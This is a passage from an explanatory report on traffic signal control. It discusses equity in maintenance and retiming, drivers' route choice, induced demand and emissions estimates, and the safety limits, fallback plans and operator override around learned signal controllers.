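Maintenance often depends on which residents report faults. Portland, Oregon, has 1,200 signals, which one of the city's engineers, quoted by FHWA, called "a lot for eight guys". The city's transport bureau asks residents to call in problems, including signals that fail to detect cars or bicycles. If two districts have ten faulty detectors each, and residents report eight in one and three in the other, a crew that repairs only the reported faults leaves two in the first district and seven in the second.

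City staff in Portland have looked into whether this happens there. In *Assessing the Equity of Portland's Traffic Signal Maintenance*, Tanaka, Koonce and colleagues (2021) evaluated both residents' requests and crews' inspection and maintenance visits, and called this a starting point. Requests alone would be a poor measure of need, since a district with few calls may have good signals or residents who have given up calling.

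Choosing streets by data avoids that problem but can bias the choice in other ways. CTR, a transport research centre at the University of Texas, built a tool that helps Austin's staff decide which signals to retime and where to install adaptive control. If a city ranks streets by the total driving time it could save, busy through roads will come first, regardless of who lives along them. Green Light has a similar bias because it estimates benefits from Google Maps driving data, which leaves out people who walk or who drive without a phone. It is unknown how much this favours richer districts. Boston's average saving across its retimed junctions, for example, doesn't show which neighbourhoods gained.

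Through traffic connects the two kinds of fairness. In the worked example, minimising total delay instead of capping the longest wait saves main-road drivers about 3,600 vehicle-seconds an hour and delays side-street drivers by about 2,150. If most main-road drivers live elsewhere, residents wait longer so that commuters can save time. But many residents use the main road too. A resident who waits 36 seconds longer to leave a side street loses no time overall if they then save 3 seconds at each of the next 12 signals, but one driving only to a nearby shop passes too few signals to make up the wait.

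To find out which districts gain, a city would have to compare junctions with similar roads and traffic in richer and poorer areas. For each junction, it would need the date of the last retiming, the condition of the detectors, the faults reported, and how long side-street drivers and pedestrians wait. Portland has some of the necessary data. PBOT has scored census tracts by race, ethnicity and income since 2017, and it has tried automatic performance measures at five junctions. But those measures depend on working detectors, as the engineer quoted by FHWA pointed out, so the worst-maintained junctions may have the least data.

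### Is equal treatment neutral?

Someone who favours a plain delay reward could defend it like this:

1. The reward counts a second of delay the same for every vehicle.
2. A rule that ignores who is driving favours nobody.
3. Differences in waiting therefore come from traffic volumes and not from the rule.
4. So the controller is neutral and needs no correction for fairness.

The argument has merit because the rule is simple, needs no information about residents, and is hard to bend in favour of streets where influential people live. Anyone who wants a different rule has to say whose time should count for more.

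The reward gives equal treatment only to vehicles that detectors register, not to people on foot. It ignores who is driving, but that isn't enough to show that a rule is neutral. Capping every wait at 90 seconds also ignores who is driving, yet it favours different people, giving side-street drivers half the average wait.

Traffic volumes depend partly on where a city built its main roads and on who can afford a car, so they aren't a neutral starting point either. *Time-Equitable Dynamic Tolling Scheme For Single Bottlenecks* (2020) distinguishes horizontal equity, which distributes costs and benefits strictly by cost or need, from vertical equity, which takes account of differences such as income and race. A delay reward is closer to horizontal equity, but it responds to the number of vehicles rather than need. A driver's third minute at a red light may also matter more than the first. Riehl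 and colleagues note that people who find a wait unfairly long are more likely to run the light.

Another reply is that elected bodies should decide what is fair, and that fairness doesn't belong in a reward. Writing about a planned trial near Brisbane, Mirjalili (2026) says in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you* that the hard part is deciding whose time matters most, and that cities should settle their public goals before they choose the technology. Seattle did something similar in 2021 with a new signal policy, which Chang, who had disputed the students' findings, described as "centered on safety and accessibility for our most vulnerable travelers" (SDOT, 2021).

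The council should decide how much fairness matters, but an engineer who leaves it out of the reward has already made that decision. A reward that only adds up delay gives no extra weight to a long wait, and the engineer may never have discussed that with anyone. A council could instead set the longest acceptable red, after seeing how much each option would delay drivers on the main road. Decisions about detectors and maintenance crews have to go through the council's budget, because no reward at a junction can make up for a detector that the city never installed.

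## Rerouting and induced demand

In most of the simulations described so far, the same vehicles follow the same streets whichever controller runs the signals. *Generalized Phase Pressure Control Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) presents a learned design related to max pressure, and its stability analysis takes the number of vehicles entering the network and the share turning each way as given. *Operation of traffic signal systems in oversaturated conditions* describes tests of timing plans for overloaded junctions. In those tests, drivers stuck in a queue couldn't take another route, choose another destination or stay at home.

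On a real street, people respond to new signal timing, some within days and others over many years. The timescales below are rough.

| Response | Example | Timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers change route | A commuter moves to a street where the lights have improved | Days to weeks |
| People make more or longer car trips | A bus passenger starts driving, or a family shops further away | Weeks to a year or two |
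| Homes and businesses move | A developer builds along the quicker road | Years to decades |

The Federal Highway Administration's *Travel and Emissions Impacts of Highway Operations Strategies* recommends that evaluations run for at least a year, and preferably two, to allow time for changes in demand to appear. The four-day test in Chattanooga and the two-week test on Seattle's 15th Avenue could capture little beyond drivers changing routes.

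When drivers change route, they move traffic from one street to another. Induced demand is extra travel across the whole city that occurs because travel has become quicker or cheaper. More traffic on a retimed street could come from either, so a city also needs counts from parallel streets to tell them apart.

### A signal that follows the traffic

Signal settings affect which routes drivers choose, and those choices affect the traffic the signals respond to. Smith (2009), in *Intelligent Control of Urban Road Networks*, credits Allsop with first pointing out, in the 1970s, that engineers need to consider route choice when they optimise signals. Dickson later gave an example in which repeatedly optimising the signals for current traffic led to a worse result than planning for drivers' response.

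Smith's example has two roads leading to the same signal, which gives green to one at a time. One road is short and narrow, and the other is longer but can pass twice as many vehicles. Suppose, for illustration, that the narrow road could pass 1,800 vehicles an hour with continuous green, and the wide one 3,600. Demand is 2,400 vehicles an hour, the wide road takes a minute longer to drive, and changing phase takes no time.

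Suppose also that the signal divides the green time so that both roads are equally saturated. This is essentially Webster's method, a standard way of calculating splits, and SCATS does something similar at its critical junctions. If 1,200 drivers choose each road, the narrow one needs two thirds of the green time and the wide one needs a third, and the junction has just enough capacity for everyone.

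Drivers on the wide road are still losing a minute, so some move to the narrow road. The signal responds by giving the narrow road more green time.

| Drivers choosing the narrow road, per hour | Its share of the green | Vehicles the junction passes per hour | Growth of the queues per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 67% | 2,400 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 77% | 2,215 | 185 |
| 1,800 | 86% | 2,057 | 343 |
| 2,400 | 100% | 1,800 | 600 |

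Long queues would normally push drivers back to the wide road, but here the signal prevents that. When two overloaded roads are equally saturated, the waits on them grow at the same rate, so the narrow road stays a minute quicker however long the queues get. Once every driver uses the narrow road, 600 more vehicles arrive each hour than can leave. After an hour, a driver joining the queue waits 20 minutes, even though the wide road is empty.

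Smith reaches the same end point with a signal that shifts green time to wherever it reduces delay for current traffic. Each adjustment would help if drivers stayed on their routes, but because they reroute, the adjustments together halve the network's capacity. Thirty years earlier, in *Traffic control and route-choice; a simple example* (1979), Smith had found that Webster's method could severely reduce a network's capacity.

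A real signal has minimum greens, which make the result less extreme because the wide road can't stay on red indefinitely. If that road gets 10 seconds of green in every 90-second cycle, the junction can pass 400 vehicles an hour there and 1,600 on the narrow road, so the queues grow by 400 an hour instead of 600. With 24 seconds, the time a pedestrian needs to cross in the earlier examples, they grow by 120 an hour, so a limit meant for pedestrians can also protect drivers from the loop. With 30 seconds, the junction can pass all 2,400 vehicles.

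### The P0 policy

Smith's remedy, called P0, multiplies the delay at the signal on each road by the road's saturation flow, which is the rate at which vehicles leave on green. It then adjusts the green times until the results are equal:

s₁d₁ = s₂d₂

The wide road's saturation flow is twice as high, so P0 keeps the wait on the narrow road twice as long. The gap between the two waits widens as both grow. Once drivers wait more than two minutes on the narrow road and one minute on the wide road, the wide road becomes quicker overall and drivers move there. At a demand of 2,400 vehicles an hour, the system can settle with 1,200 on each road and steady queues of 40 cars on the narrow road and 20 on the wide one. If demand rises towards 3,600, more drivers take the wide road, which eventually gets nearly all the green.

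P0 maximises capacity rather than minimising journey times. At this demand, a fixed plan that gave the wide road 60 percent of the green would make total journey times about a minute shorter than under P0. About 720 drivers an hour would use the narrow road and wait a minute longer at the signal than those on the wide road, where there would be hardly any queue. However, an engineer would have to know the demand to choose that plan, whereas P0 needs only the delays and saturation flows at the junction.

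Under P0, traffic can also settle into an inefficient pattern when demand is lower. In *Adjustment process of decentralised signal control policies with route choices*, Satsukawa, Iryo and colleagues (2025) modelled two roads with the same 2:1 ratio and a minimum green of 1 percent. Near capacity, P0 moved drivers to the wide road as intended. At about half that demand, with a standard delay formula, the model had two stable outcomes, and total travel time was lower when everyone used the short road.

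The outcome depended on what had happened before. As demand rose, drivers stayed on the short road until it became too slow, and then many switched at once. As demand fell, they stayed on the wide road and the signal kept serving them, although the short road would now have been better for everyone. Satsukawa and colleagues suggest guiding drivers back to the shorter route after the peak. In their model, drivers settle into a new pattern at each level of demand. That could take days on a real street, so it is less clear that the same thing would happen within one evening.

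Max pressure has a different problem with route choice. Varaiya's guarantee of bounded queues assumes that drivers keep to their routes. In *Traffic control and route choice; capacity maximization and stability*, Smith, Liu and Mounce (2015) constructed a junction where a smoothed version of the rule fails when drivers change routes. A short road can pass 2 vehicles a second, and three longer roads that share a green can pass 1 each. The short road must have green for at least three sevenths of the time, which limits the junction to about 2.57 vehicles a second.

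Drivers accept a longer wait on the short road because it saves them driving time. Its queue therefore produces more pressure than the other three together, and the rule keeps shifting green time to it. Even with all the green, the short road passes only 2 vehicles a second, so the queues grow without limit at a demand of 2.3 vehicles a second, which P0 can serve.

Smith and colleagues also prove that P0 can meet any steady demand within capacity in a general network, but their model has no explicit queues. Viti, Huang and Mounce, in *With spatial queueing, the P0 responsive traffic signal control policy may fail*, found that the guarantee can fail when queues take up road space. *Traffic control which maximises network throughput* reports that when demand exceeds capacity, both P0 and max pressure can let fewer vehicles through as more arrive. This evidence is all mathematical, and Smith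 called for careful trials on real streets.

### Training with drivers who respond

A learning controller can encounter the same loop during training if its simulator lets drivers adapt. *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption* (HEP Journals, 2026) describes how Xiang and colleagues did this with a deep Q-network. After each simulated round of travel, drivers revise their routes and departure times based on their experience. The controller takes each road's traffic and capacity as input and adjusts the splits. Its reward penalises the total performance lost between a disruption and recovery.

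In one test, roads at five-way junctions lost 75 percent of their capacity. The controller reduced the total loss by 24 percent compared with a rule that equalises saturation and by 67 percent compared with fixed-time control. The loss was also about 15 percent lower than with a reward based on total travel cost. The test covered recovery from disruptions on standard research networks, so it provides little evidence about ordinary rush hours.

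Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming*, also let simulated travellers decide whether to drive at all. They simulated downtown Denver over 60 days. The signals followed a fixed timing plan each morning, which the software could revise from day to day. To revise the plan, the software tries 50 slightly altered versions in an offline simulator, estimates which direction of change is best and moves the splits a little that way.

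The simulated travellers learn gradually. If a trip becomes three minutes quicker, after one day they expect to save one minute, after two days 1.7 minutes and after three days 2.1 minutes. For each minute they expect to save, the part of demand that can change grows by about 5 percent.

In principle, a change to the signals affects the result in two ways:

total effect = effect on today's traffic + effect of the traffic that the change attracts or deters

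Jiang and colleagues leave out the second term because a city doesn't know how demand will respond. Although their method is designed for changing demand, it optimises each plan for the current traffic without anticipating the traffic that plan will induce. It then waits for travellers to adjust and optimises again. This can lead to a plan that suits the traffic it has attracted, even though a different plan would have attracted less traffic and worked better overall. The researchers report less congestion and higher throughput than with a static plan or a responsive one, including when the offline simulator had the wrong demand and routes.

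### The argument for induced demand

The case against retiming signals to speed up cars goes roughly like this:

1. Better signal timing makes car journeys quicker.
2. When driving takes less time, people drive more.
3. The extra traffic causes delay and burns fuel.
4. So part of the saving disappears, and over time perhaps all of it.

The best evidence for the second premise comes from road building. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2011) compared US metropolitan areas over two decades and found that 10 percent more interstate lane-miles led to roughly 10 percent more driving on those highways. At that rate, adding lanes does not reduce congestion in the long run.

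Studies of induced travel must account for governments often building roads where they expect traffic to grow. *Road Expansion, Urban Growth, and Induced Travel* found that this happened in California, but that road expansion also induced travel in both the short and longer run. Its estimates were generally lower than those of earlier studies. It also found that development had moved towards the improved freeways, which is the slowest of the three responses to expansion.

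Retiming a signal to waste less green time adds capacity, as a new lane does, because junctions limit how much traffic most city streets can carry. The Federal Highway Administration sees no reason in principle why measures like this should affect demand differently from road building, but it doubts that the demand figures for new lanes can be applied directly. Those figures don't show whether the lanes were in congested places, and a driver typically uses an improved road for only part of a trip.

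### Evidence from signals

The most direct evidence comes from simulations by Stathopoulos and Noland (2003) of a coordinated signal and a merge on a main road. *Flow Improvements and Vehicle Emissions* (Noland and Quddus, 2005) describes the results. Smoother traffic at first reduced emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons. The researchers then added vehicles until the benefit was gone, which happened quickly. The traffic growth needed was well within the range that studies of induced travel had estimated. The simulations show how much extra traffic would cancel the benefit, but not whether that traffic would appear.

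Noland and Quddus applied the method to a motorway merge with an added lane. With older cars, the lane cut carbon monoxide by 44 percent, and a 24 percent increase in traffic cancelled that reduction. If every extra trip began with a cold engine, which pollutes more, a 16 percent increase was enough. They also describe a study in which Dowling used a detailed model of travel and land use and found no significant rise in emissions from induced travel. The projects he studied were small, so his model may have been too imprecise to detect a rise.

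The Federal Highway Administration tested better signal timing along a simulated corridor. It estimated that traffic would grow by 3 percent, not counting changes in land use or car ownership. This growth lengthened travel times by 1.2 percent, but they stayed much shorter than before the retiming. Even with 10 percent more through traffic, the corridor performed better than it had with its old timing.

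Field evidence is scarce. The same study looked at ramp meters in Atlanta, which are signals that control how fast cars enter a freeway. At some places they had little effect on travel times. Where journeys got quicker, there was no discernible increase in driving over more than a year. This is evidence against a large, rapid response, but the savings were fairly small and a year is too short for homes and businesses to move. Ramp meters also hold cars back at the entrance, which retimed street signals usually don't.

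### How much of a saving survives

Suppose a car trip takes 20 minutes, including 5 minutes of delay at signals, and retiming cuts that delay by one minute. Journey time falls by 5 percent. How much traffic grows depends on the elasticity, the percentage change in traffic for each 1 percent change in journey time. The table uses plausible round figures of −0.5 for the short run and −1.0 for the long run.

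Extra traffic slows everyone down again. In the Federal Highway Administration test, 3 percent more traffic added 1.2 percent to travel times, or 0.4 percent for each 1 percent. If e is the size of the elasticity without its minus sign, the time saving that remains is

5% / (1 + 0.4e)

The last two rows assume that retiming alone would cut emissions by 4 or 10 percent, and that this cut shrinks in step with the time saving.

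| | No response | Elasticity −0.5 | Elasticity −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra traffic | 0 | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Time saved per trip | 60 seconds | 50 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Change in total signal delay | −20% | −15% | −11% |
| Emissions, starting from a 4% cut | −4% | −1.3% | +0.6% |
| Emissions, starting from a 10% cut | −10% | −6.4% | −3.8% |

Drivers keep most of their time saving at either elasticity, but new trips can cancel out a small cut in emissions. Each new trip adds a whole trip's emissions, while retiming removes only a small part of the emissions from each existing trip.

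The result also depends on how full the road is, because a few more cars cause much more delay close to capacity. If each 1 percent of extra traffic added 2 percent to journey times, drivers would keep 30 of the 60 seconds at the lower elasticity and 20 at the higher one.

### Emissions claims that assume fixed traffic

Many published estimates don't account for changes in how much or where people drive in response to new signal timings. Rodier, Handy and Boarnet (2014), in *Impacts of Traffic Operations Strategies on Passenger Vehicle Use*, reviewed four studies in which signal coordination cut greenhouse gas emissions by 1 to 10 percent. None of the four allowed for induced travel, so the reviewers think the estimates are probably too high. Only one study, which found a 4 percent cut near Paris, used vehicle movements measured on the street.

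Google estimates that Green Light can cut emissions at junctions by up to 10 percent. According to a footnote to Google's *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI*, the figure for the reduction in stops comes from traffic data before and after the changes, but the emissions figure comes from a model that treats all traffic as a single type of fuel-burning vehicle. The page doesn't mention any allowance for extra traffic.

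If junctions account for 40 percent of a trip's emissions, cutting junction emissions by 10 percent cuts the trip's emissions by 4 percent. That would move Green Light's best case from the last row of the table to the row above, where long-run traffic growth cancels the benefit. But retiming a single junction would save far less than a minute, so it would attract much less traffic than the table assumes.

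Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) give a much larger estimate in *Big-data empowered traffic signal control could reduce urban carbon emission*. They found that adaptive signals in China's 100 most congested cities would shorten trips by 11 percent at peak times and 8 percent at other times. Electropages' *How Big Data Could Reduce Traffic Carbon Emissions* (2025) reports that, in simulations, this would save over 31 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Neither the study's abstract nor the Electropages article mentions induced traffic.

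The saving is about 3 percent of the 996 million tonnes that Electropages gives for China's transport emissions in 2021. The 100 cities produce only part of that total, so their traffic would have to grow by more than 3 percent to cancel the saving. At an elasticity of −0.5, cutting trip times by 8 to 11 percent would bring about 4 to 5.5 percent more traffic, before the delay it causes discourages some of it. Induced traffic could therefore cancel a good part of the estimated saving, and how much depends on the cities' share of emissions.

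The Federal Highway Administration's results changed considerably when it included changes in demand. Various measures to improve traffic flow, mostly on highways, cut emissions in a San Diego corridor by 2 to 9 percent with traffic held fixed. In a model of the San Francisco Bay Area that let travel and land use respond, the results ranged from a 1.5 percent fall in regional carbon dioxide emissions to a 1.0 percent rise. The two figures cover different areas, so induced demand alone doesn't explain the gap between them.

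Xie, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Traffic Flow Improvements*, surveyed practitioners and received 23 replies. They found that very few agencies consider induced demand, probably because it is hard to model.

### The dispute over Denny Way

In 2019, Seattle planned to spend about $9.8 million on adaptive signals along Denny Way, a few blocks south of Mercer Street. In *The $10 Million Plan for Adaptive Signals on Denny Way*, Packer (2019) argued that a quicker route to the freeway would attract more drivers. The city's transport department told Packer that it did not expect traffic volumes to change significantly, but Packer pointed out that it had repeatedly publicised how many cars the same kind of system was moving on Mercer.

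The department also said it didn't expect waits to change at peak times, since the aim was to move more vehicles outside the peak. If peak journeys don't get quicker, more people have no reason to drive then, which weakens Packer's prediction because it was mainly about the peak. But off-peak journeys were supposed to improve, and the department gave no reason why traffic wouldn't grow at those times.

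The city claimed that drivers on Mercer heading for the freeway in the evening peak saved 8.6 minutes, and that a commuter's carbon emissions fell by 367 pounds a year. A saving of 8.6 minutes is large enough to change how people travel. If one bus passenger switched to driving 5 miles each way on 258 days a year, in a car that does 25 miles to the gallon and emits about 20 pounds of carbon dioxide per gallon, that would add about 2,060 pounds a year, as much as five or six existing commuters save.

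Packer's article gives no traffic counts from before and after the change on Mercer, so it can't show whether this happened. To settle the question on Denny Way, the city would need a year or two of traffic counts there and on parallel streets, bus passenger numbers, and a similar corridor that kept its old signals for comparison.

### What extra trips are worth

Extra trips also benefit the people who make them, who may reach a better job or visit a relative more often. Jiang and colleagues include this in their objective, which adds up the benefit of every completed trip minus its travel cost. A plan that deterred people from travelling could therefore score badly even if it left the streets clear. The objective has no separate term for emissions or for effects on people who live along the road.

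On a busy road, though, new drivers can gain much less time than everyone else loses. In the table's long-run case, 1,000 existing drivers each save 43 seconds instead of 60, so the extra traffic takes about 17,000 seconds from them in total. The 36 new drivers each gain at most 43 seconds compared with how they travelled before, because anyone who would have gained more would already have been driving. They probably gain about half that on average, or under 800 seconds in total. Retiming still saves time overall, but the extra trips reduce the benefit.

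The other main reply is that signals save too little time to matter. The Federal Highway Administration generally assumes that most signal projects induce relatively little travel, and Xie and colleagues say induced travel is usually less of a concern when engineers retime a single junction. If a retiming saves 5 seconds on a 20-minute trip, even an elasticity of −1.0 implies only about 0.4 percent more traffic, which would be hard to detect amid ordinary day-to-day variation. But a citywide adaptive system that saves 5 seconds at each of 20 signals shortens the same trip by about 8 percent, which implies about 8 percent more traffic at the same elasticity.

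Leaving signals badly timed would be a crude way to limit traffic, since it also delays buses and wastes fuel. *Road Expansion, Urban Growth, and Induced Travel* recommends putting more effort into road pricing and managing roadside development. A city can also give the time saved by better signals to people who aren't driving. The International Transport Forum's *Enhanced signalling* notes that signals can shorten bus and cycle journeys, which may encourage people to switch to those modes. On Denny Way, some of the time could have gone to pedestrians crossing at Westlake Avenue. Packer found that they had about ten seconds to cross four lanes and had to wait another 70 if they missed the chance.

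## Safety limits, fallback and operator override

A learned policy sends requests to the controller in the roadside cabinet, which determines whether and when to change the lamps. Separate hardware checks what the lamps show. SCOOT, SCATS and ordinary actuated signals also rely on these layers, which are older than reinforcement learning. The layers are very good at preventing dangerous combinations of lights. They do much less about a signal that is safe but badly timed, so a city also needs staff who can notice bad timing and step in.

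### From a request to the lamps

The table follows a policy's request to give the side street a green while the main street still has one.

| Check | What happens | Source of the US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted phases | The controller refuses any set of greens whose movements conflict | National manual and the city's settings |
| Minimum green | The main street keeps its green until the minimum has run | The city's settings, based on engineering guidance |
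| Pedestrian clearance | Anyone already crossing beside the main-street traffic gets time to finish | National manual, chapter 4I |
| Yellow and all-red | The controller times both in full before it starts the new green | National manual, chapter 4F |
| Conflict monitor | If conflicting greens appear anyway, the junction starts flashing | National manual, chapter 4G, and the equipment standard NEMA TS 2 |

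Some states publish the national manual, the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, with their own changes. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. In the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's edition, a yellow should last 3 to 6 seconds, and its length shall not vary from cycle to cycle within a timing plan, so a policy can choose when the yellow starts but not how long it lasts. The all-red can run longer when a detector predicts that a driver will run the light, but the controller generally can't shorten it.

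*Chapter 4I. Pedestrian Control Features* requires conflicting traffic to face a red light during the walk signal and the flashing hand, and for at least 2 seconds afterwards. It recommends the 7-second walk signal and the walking speed of 3.5 feet per second used in the earlier examples, though the walk signal can be as short as 4 seconds where conditions allow. The walk signal and clearance together should also be long enough for someone walking at 3 feet per second to get from the push button to the far side of the road. With a 7-second walk signal and a button 6 feet from the kerb, this adds time only on crossings wider than 105 feet.

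The conflict monitor compares the voltages at the lamps with a list of greens that may appear together. If it finds a forbidden pair, it disconnects the lamps from the controller and makes them flash, usually yellow for the main street and red for the others, or red in every direction. Wisconsin DOT's manual requires the flashing to continue even if someone removes the controller or the monitor, and it also requires a switch to start the flashing by hand.

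Britain divides the rules differently, with the Department for Transport's *Traffic Signs Manual* covering timing, and the product specification TOPAS 2500 and the European standard EN 12675 covering how controllers behave and fail. Amber always lasts 3 seconds, and engineers set the intergreen, the gap between conflicting greens, for each pair of movements. A British signal with a dangerous fault goes dark instead of flashing. In Greater Manchester, Watts told Searles that reinforcement learning could tune the timing "whilst retaining all safety critical features".

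### Action masking

A city can also prevent a policy from making illegal requests. Kwesiga and colleagues do this with action masking. Their network scores each of eight pairs of movements, and the software replaces the score of every illegal pair with a very large negative number. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, giving each illegal pair a probability of effectively zero.

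Suppose eastbound and westbound traffic both have a green light, but only the eastbound green has reached its minimum duration. The controller can keep both greens or replace the eastbound one with a left turn that runs safely beside the westbound traffic. It can't give the cross street a green yet, because both main-street greens must end first and the westbound one hasn't reached its minimum. If the network scores keeping both greens at 2, the left turn at 1.5 and the cross street at 3, then without a mask to rule out the cross street, it would pick that option 63 percent of the time. With the mask, it keeps both greens 62 percent of the time and starts the left turn 38 percent of the time.

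A mask on the policy's actions rules out illegal requests, whereas a penalty in the reward would only make them unlikely. This works only if the mask contains the same rules as the controller. If the mask requires 15 seconds for pedestrian clearance and the controller requires 17, the street stays safe because the controller enforces its own limit, but the policy's request takes effect two seconds late.

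Software without a learned policy can also check its requests. Wang and colleagues report that in Chattanooga, a program fetched each new set of splits, verified that the controllers could legitimately run it, and then sent it on.

### Legal signals, bad timing

None of these checks detects a signal that never turns green. In the Manchester simulation where pedestrians waited more than 14 minutes on average, the controller could keep them waiting without breaking any safety rule. Pedestrian clearance protects people only once the walk signal has started, and a conflict monitor detects no conflict when one road stays green. Kwesiga and colleagues list three constraints: minimum greens, clearance intervals and the separation of main-street and cross-street movements. A policy can meet all three without ever serving one of the phases.

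NTCIP Unleashed, a blog by an engineer who runs signals, describes two functions in some controllers, "cycle fault" and "cycle fail", that check whether a vehicle phase has had a call for too long without a green. If one has, the controller can switch to all-red flash or drop out of coordination and run on its own. This helps drivers on side streets, but flashing would be a poor remedy for pedestrians because their signals go dark when the others flash.

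The national manual doesn't supply the missing number. Wisconsin DOT's edition says that signal operation shall "take into consideration the needs of all modes", which is too vague to program. Where people regularly cross, it recommends giving them enough time in every cycle or a way to request it. The rules for bus priority are firmer, since the controller may not skip a walk signal for a bus unless it also skips the parallel vehicle green. But that rule exempts phases in which only pedestrians move, the kind the Manchester controller neglected.

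A learned controller that adjusts a repeating cycle gives every phase a turn, as SCOOT does, but one that can pick any phase next needs a separate limit on how long a phase can wait. Chen and colleagues cite a review in which 62 percent of learned designs picked the next phase and its length, while 32 percent adjusted a repeating cycle.

A mask can guarantee a maximum wait by restricting which phases the controller can choose. Suppose a city promises a walk signal within 90 seconds of a button press. At 60 seconds, the software removes every option except the walk phase. It needs the remaining 30 seconds because another phase may have just started a 24-second walk and clearance, followed by 5 seconds of yellow and all-red.

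The limit on waiting time also has to be achievable. Suppose two phases need 29 seconds each so that people can cross, and two left-turn phases need 10 seconds each. A full round then takes at least 78 seconds, and a pedestrian who just misses a 7-second walk signal waits at least 71 seconds. A 60-second limit at that junction would force the controller to skip other phases, so whoever sets the limit needs to know the junction's layout.

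### When a button sticks or a connection drops

Controllers check their detectors for implausible readings, such as a loop that never registers a car or registers one constantly. NTCIP Unleashed (2012) describes a similar fault, a push button stuck in the pressed position. In its example, the crossing needs 45 seconds for the walk signal, clearance, yellow and all-red, but the plan allots that movement only 25 seconds of a 90-second cycle.

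The coordination plan normally works because few people press the pedestrian button and the signal can recover after each press. When the button is stuck, the phase runs 20 seconds over in every cycle, so the controller never gets back in step with its neighbours. Its diagnostics raise an alarm, the central system picks it up, and the engineer gets an email. Until someone fixes the button, the lights on the street still operate legally, but their coordination doesn't work. The fault has the same effect as pedestrian recall, so it shows that the plan could never have coped with regular pedestrians.

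A failed detector can do more harm under a learned policy than under an actuated controller. Actuated controllers usually treat a failed loop as a constant call for green, which wastes green time but serves everyone. A policy that reads vehicle counts may instead receive a zero, the same value it would get from an empty road, and could leave a full approach on red unless other software flags the fault. Once the fault is flagged, the software has to substitute an estimate, as the team in Richardson did, or return the junction to the ordinary controller.

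A lost connection affects many junctions at once. In *Park City's 'Smart' Traffic Signals Became 'Dumb' Ones, Causing Traffic Jam*, by Means, the town's transport planning manager, Alfred Knotts, describes how its adaptive signals fell back to giving every movement equal time after a server failure cut the Utah Department of Transportation off from them. At one junction, the adaptive system would typically have given a lone car on the side road about 10 seconds and the other traffic up to 210. Equal timing cut the busy movement's share from as much as 95 percent to 50, roughly halving the number of cars that could get through. Traffic backed up for several miles in the hour after 5 pm, and the connection came back at about 8:30 pm.

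The fallback worked as a safety measure. Knotts knew of no crashes, though he worried about emergency vehicles trying to get through the queue. But the fallback plan didn't fit the evening traffic. In Kelowna, Canada, junctions also revert to fixed timing if the adaptive system fails or someone turns it off, according to the City of Kelowna's *We just saved residents 20,000 hours*. Fallback plans go out of date like any others, and they are easy to forget because they rarely run.

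### What operators can do

Operators in a control room need to know who or what is running each junction. RSMP Nordic's *Signal Exchange List*, which defines messages for controllers in the Nordic countries, has separate states for local mode, lost communications and a serious fault that has left the signal flashing yellow or dark. The operator can then intervene in several ways.

| Action | Effect | Typical reason |
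|---|---|---|
| Force a plan | A stored plan replaces the adaptive timing | A match ends or a road closes |
| Hold a phase | One green lasts longer than usual | A queue is about to reach a freeway |
| Return to local control | The roadside controller ignores the central computer and runs its own plan or actuated rules | Bad sensor data or faulty central software |
| Call for police control | An officer steps through the phases from the cabinet or directs traffic by hand | A crash, a procession or a power cut |

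The safety limits still apply to the first three. An operator who forces the side street to green has to wait for the main street's minimum green, yellow and all-red, just as a policy does. An officer at the cabinet decides when each green ends, but the controller normally still times the yellow. When an officer directs traffic by hand, safety depends on the officer.

Most interventions are routine. FHWA's timing manual includes a checklist of responses to events such as public complaints and bad weather. In Park City, the state ran the adaptive signals day to day, but the city took over for its peak event season and managed them according to the traffic from each event.

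New software gets closer attention, though few cities could watch hundreds of junctions as closely as researchers and city engineers watched a test in Chattanooga. On each of the four test days, they met online 15 minutes before the start and recorded the existing timings so that they could restore them afterwards. During the test they watched live connections to all four controllers and camera views of the junctions and of a highway exit where a long queue would be dangerous. They also had a dashboard of the sensor readings, because the software's decisions can be reasonable given its readings even when those readings are wrong.

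### Cities that switched adaptive control off

Omaha, Nebraska, put adaptive control on Dodge Street and 84th Street, two of its main roads. *Evaluating ASCT Operations for Dodge Street Corridor* (Sharma, Poddar et al., 2021) found that the first version didn't improve travel times on Dodge Street. A second version did slightly better, but trips still took longer than under the old signal plans, usually by less than 10 percent. Performance got much worse when the road was over capacity, and the city switched the system off there for the afternoon peak.

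The results for side streets are less clear. According to the report's abstract, adaptive control increased side-street delay in most scenarios, but according to one passage of its summary, the second version reduced it at most junctions in peak periods. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the system couldn't beat good fixed plans when traffic followed its usual pattern. It did respond when that pattern changed, shortening the signal cycles as traffic fell during the COVID-19 lockdown.

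This test was harder than most for adaptive systems because the old plans were well timed. Some earlier American trials also had mixed results. FHWA began testing three adaptive designs in four places in 1996, and none consistently improved travel time and delay (FHWA, 2018).

The National Academies asked agencies why they had turned systems off. The few that had done so gave little detail, but their reasons included badly placed detectors, budget cuts, construction that removed detectors, conflicts with freeway ramp signals and a lack of benefit. Other users complained that the systems were a "black box" and skipped some phases. The National Academies attributed complaints such as skipped phases mainly to hardware and a lack of expertise or local support, rather than to the systems' design.

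Agencies rarely switched their systems off, though. National Academies Press reported that most systems from the previous 20 years were still running, and about 73 percent of the agencies would have installed the same system again. That share was about 90 percent among agencies with at least 50 adaptive junctions and 47 percent among the rest, probably because larger programmes have more staff to look after the systems. A city testing a learned policy at three junctions is in the same weaker position as the smaller programmes. None of these agencies ran a learned policy, so their experience is only a rough guide, but a learned policy needs detectors and skilled staff just as much.

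### Crashes

Sharma and colleagues had also planned to measure the effect on safety in Omaha, but the pandemic cut the study short. Crashes are rare, so this evidence takes a long time to collect. If each junction has five crashes a year and new signals prevent one in ten, a city would need about 150 junctions, with a year of data before the change and a year after, to see the difference clearly. The totals would be about 760 and 684 crashes, a gap of 76, which is twice what chance alone would typically produce. Street trials of learned policies have been far too small to detect such a difference.

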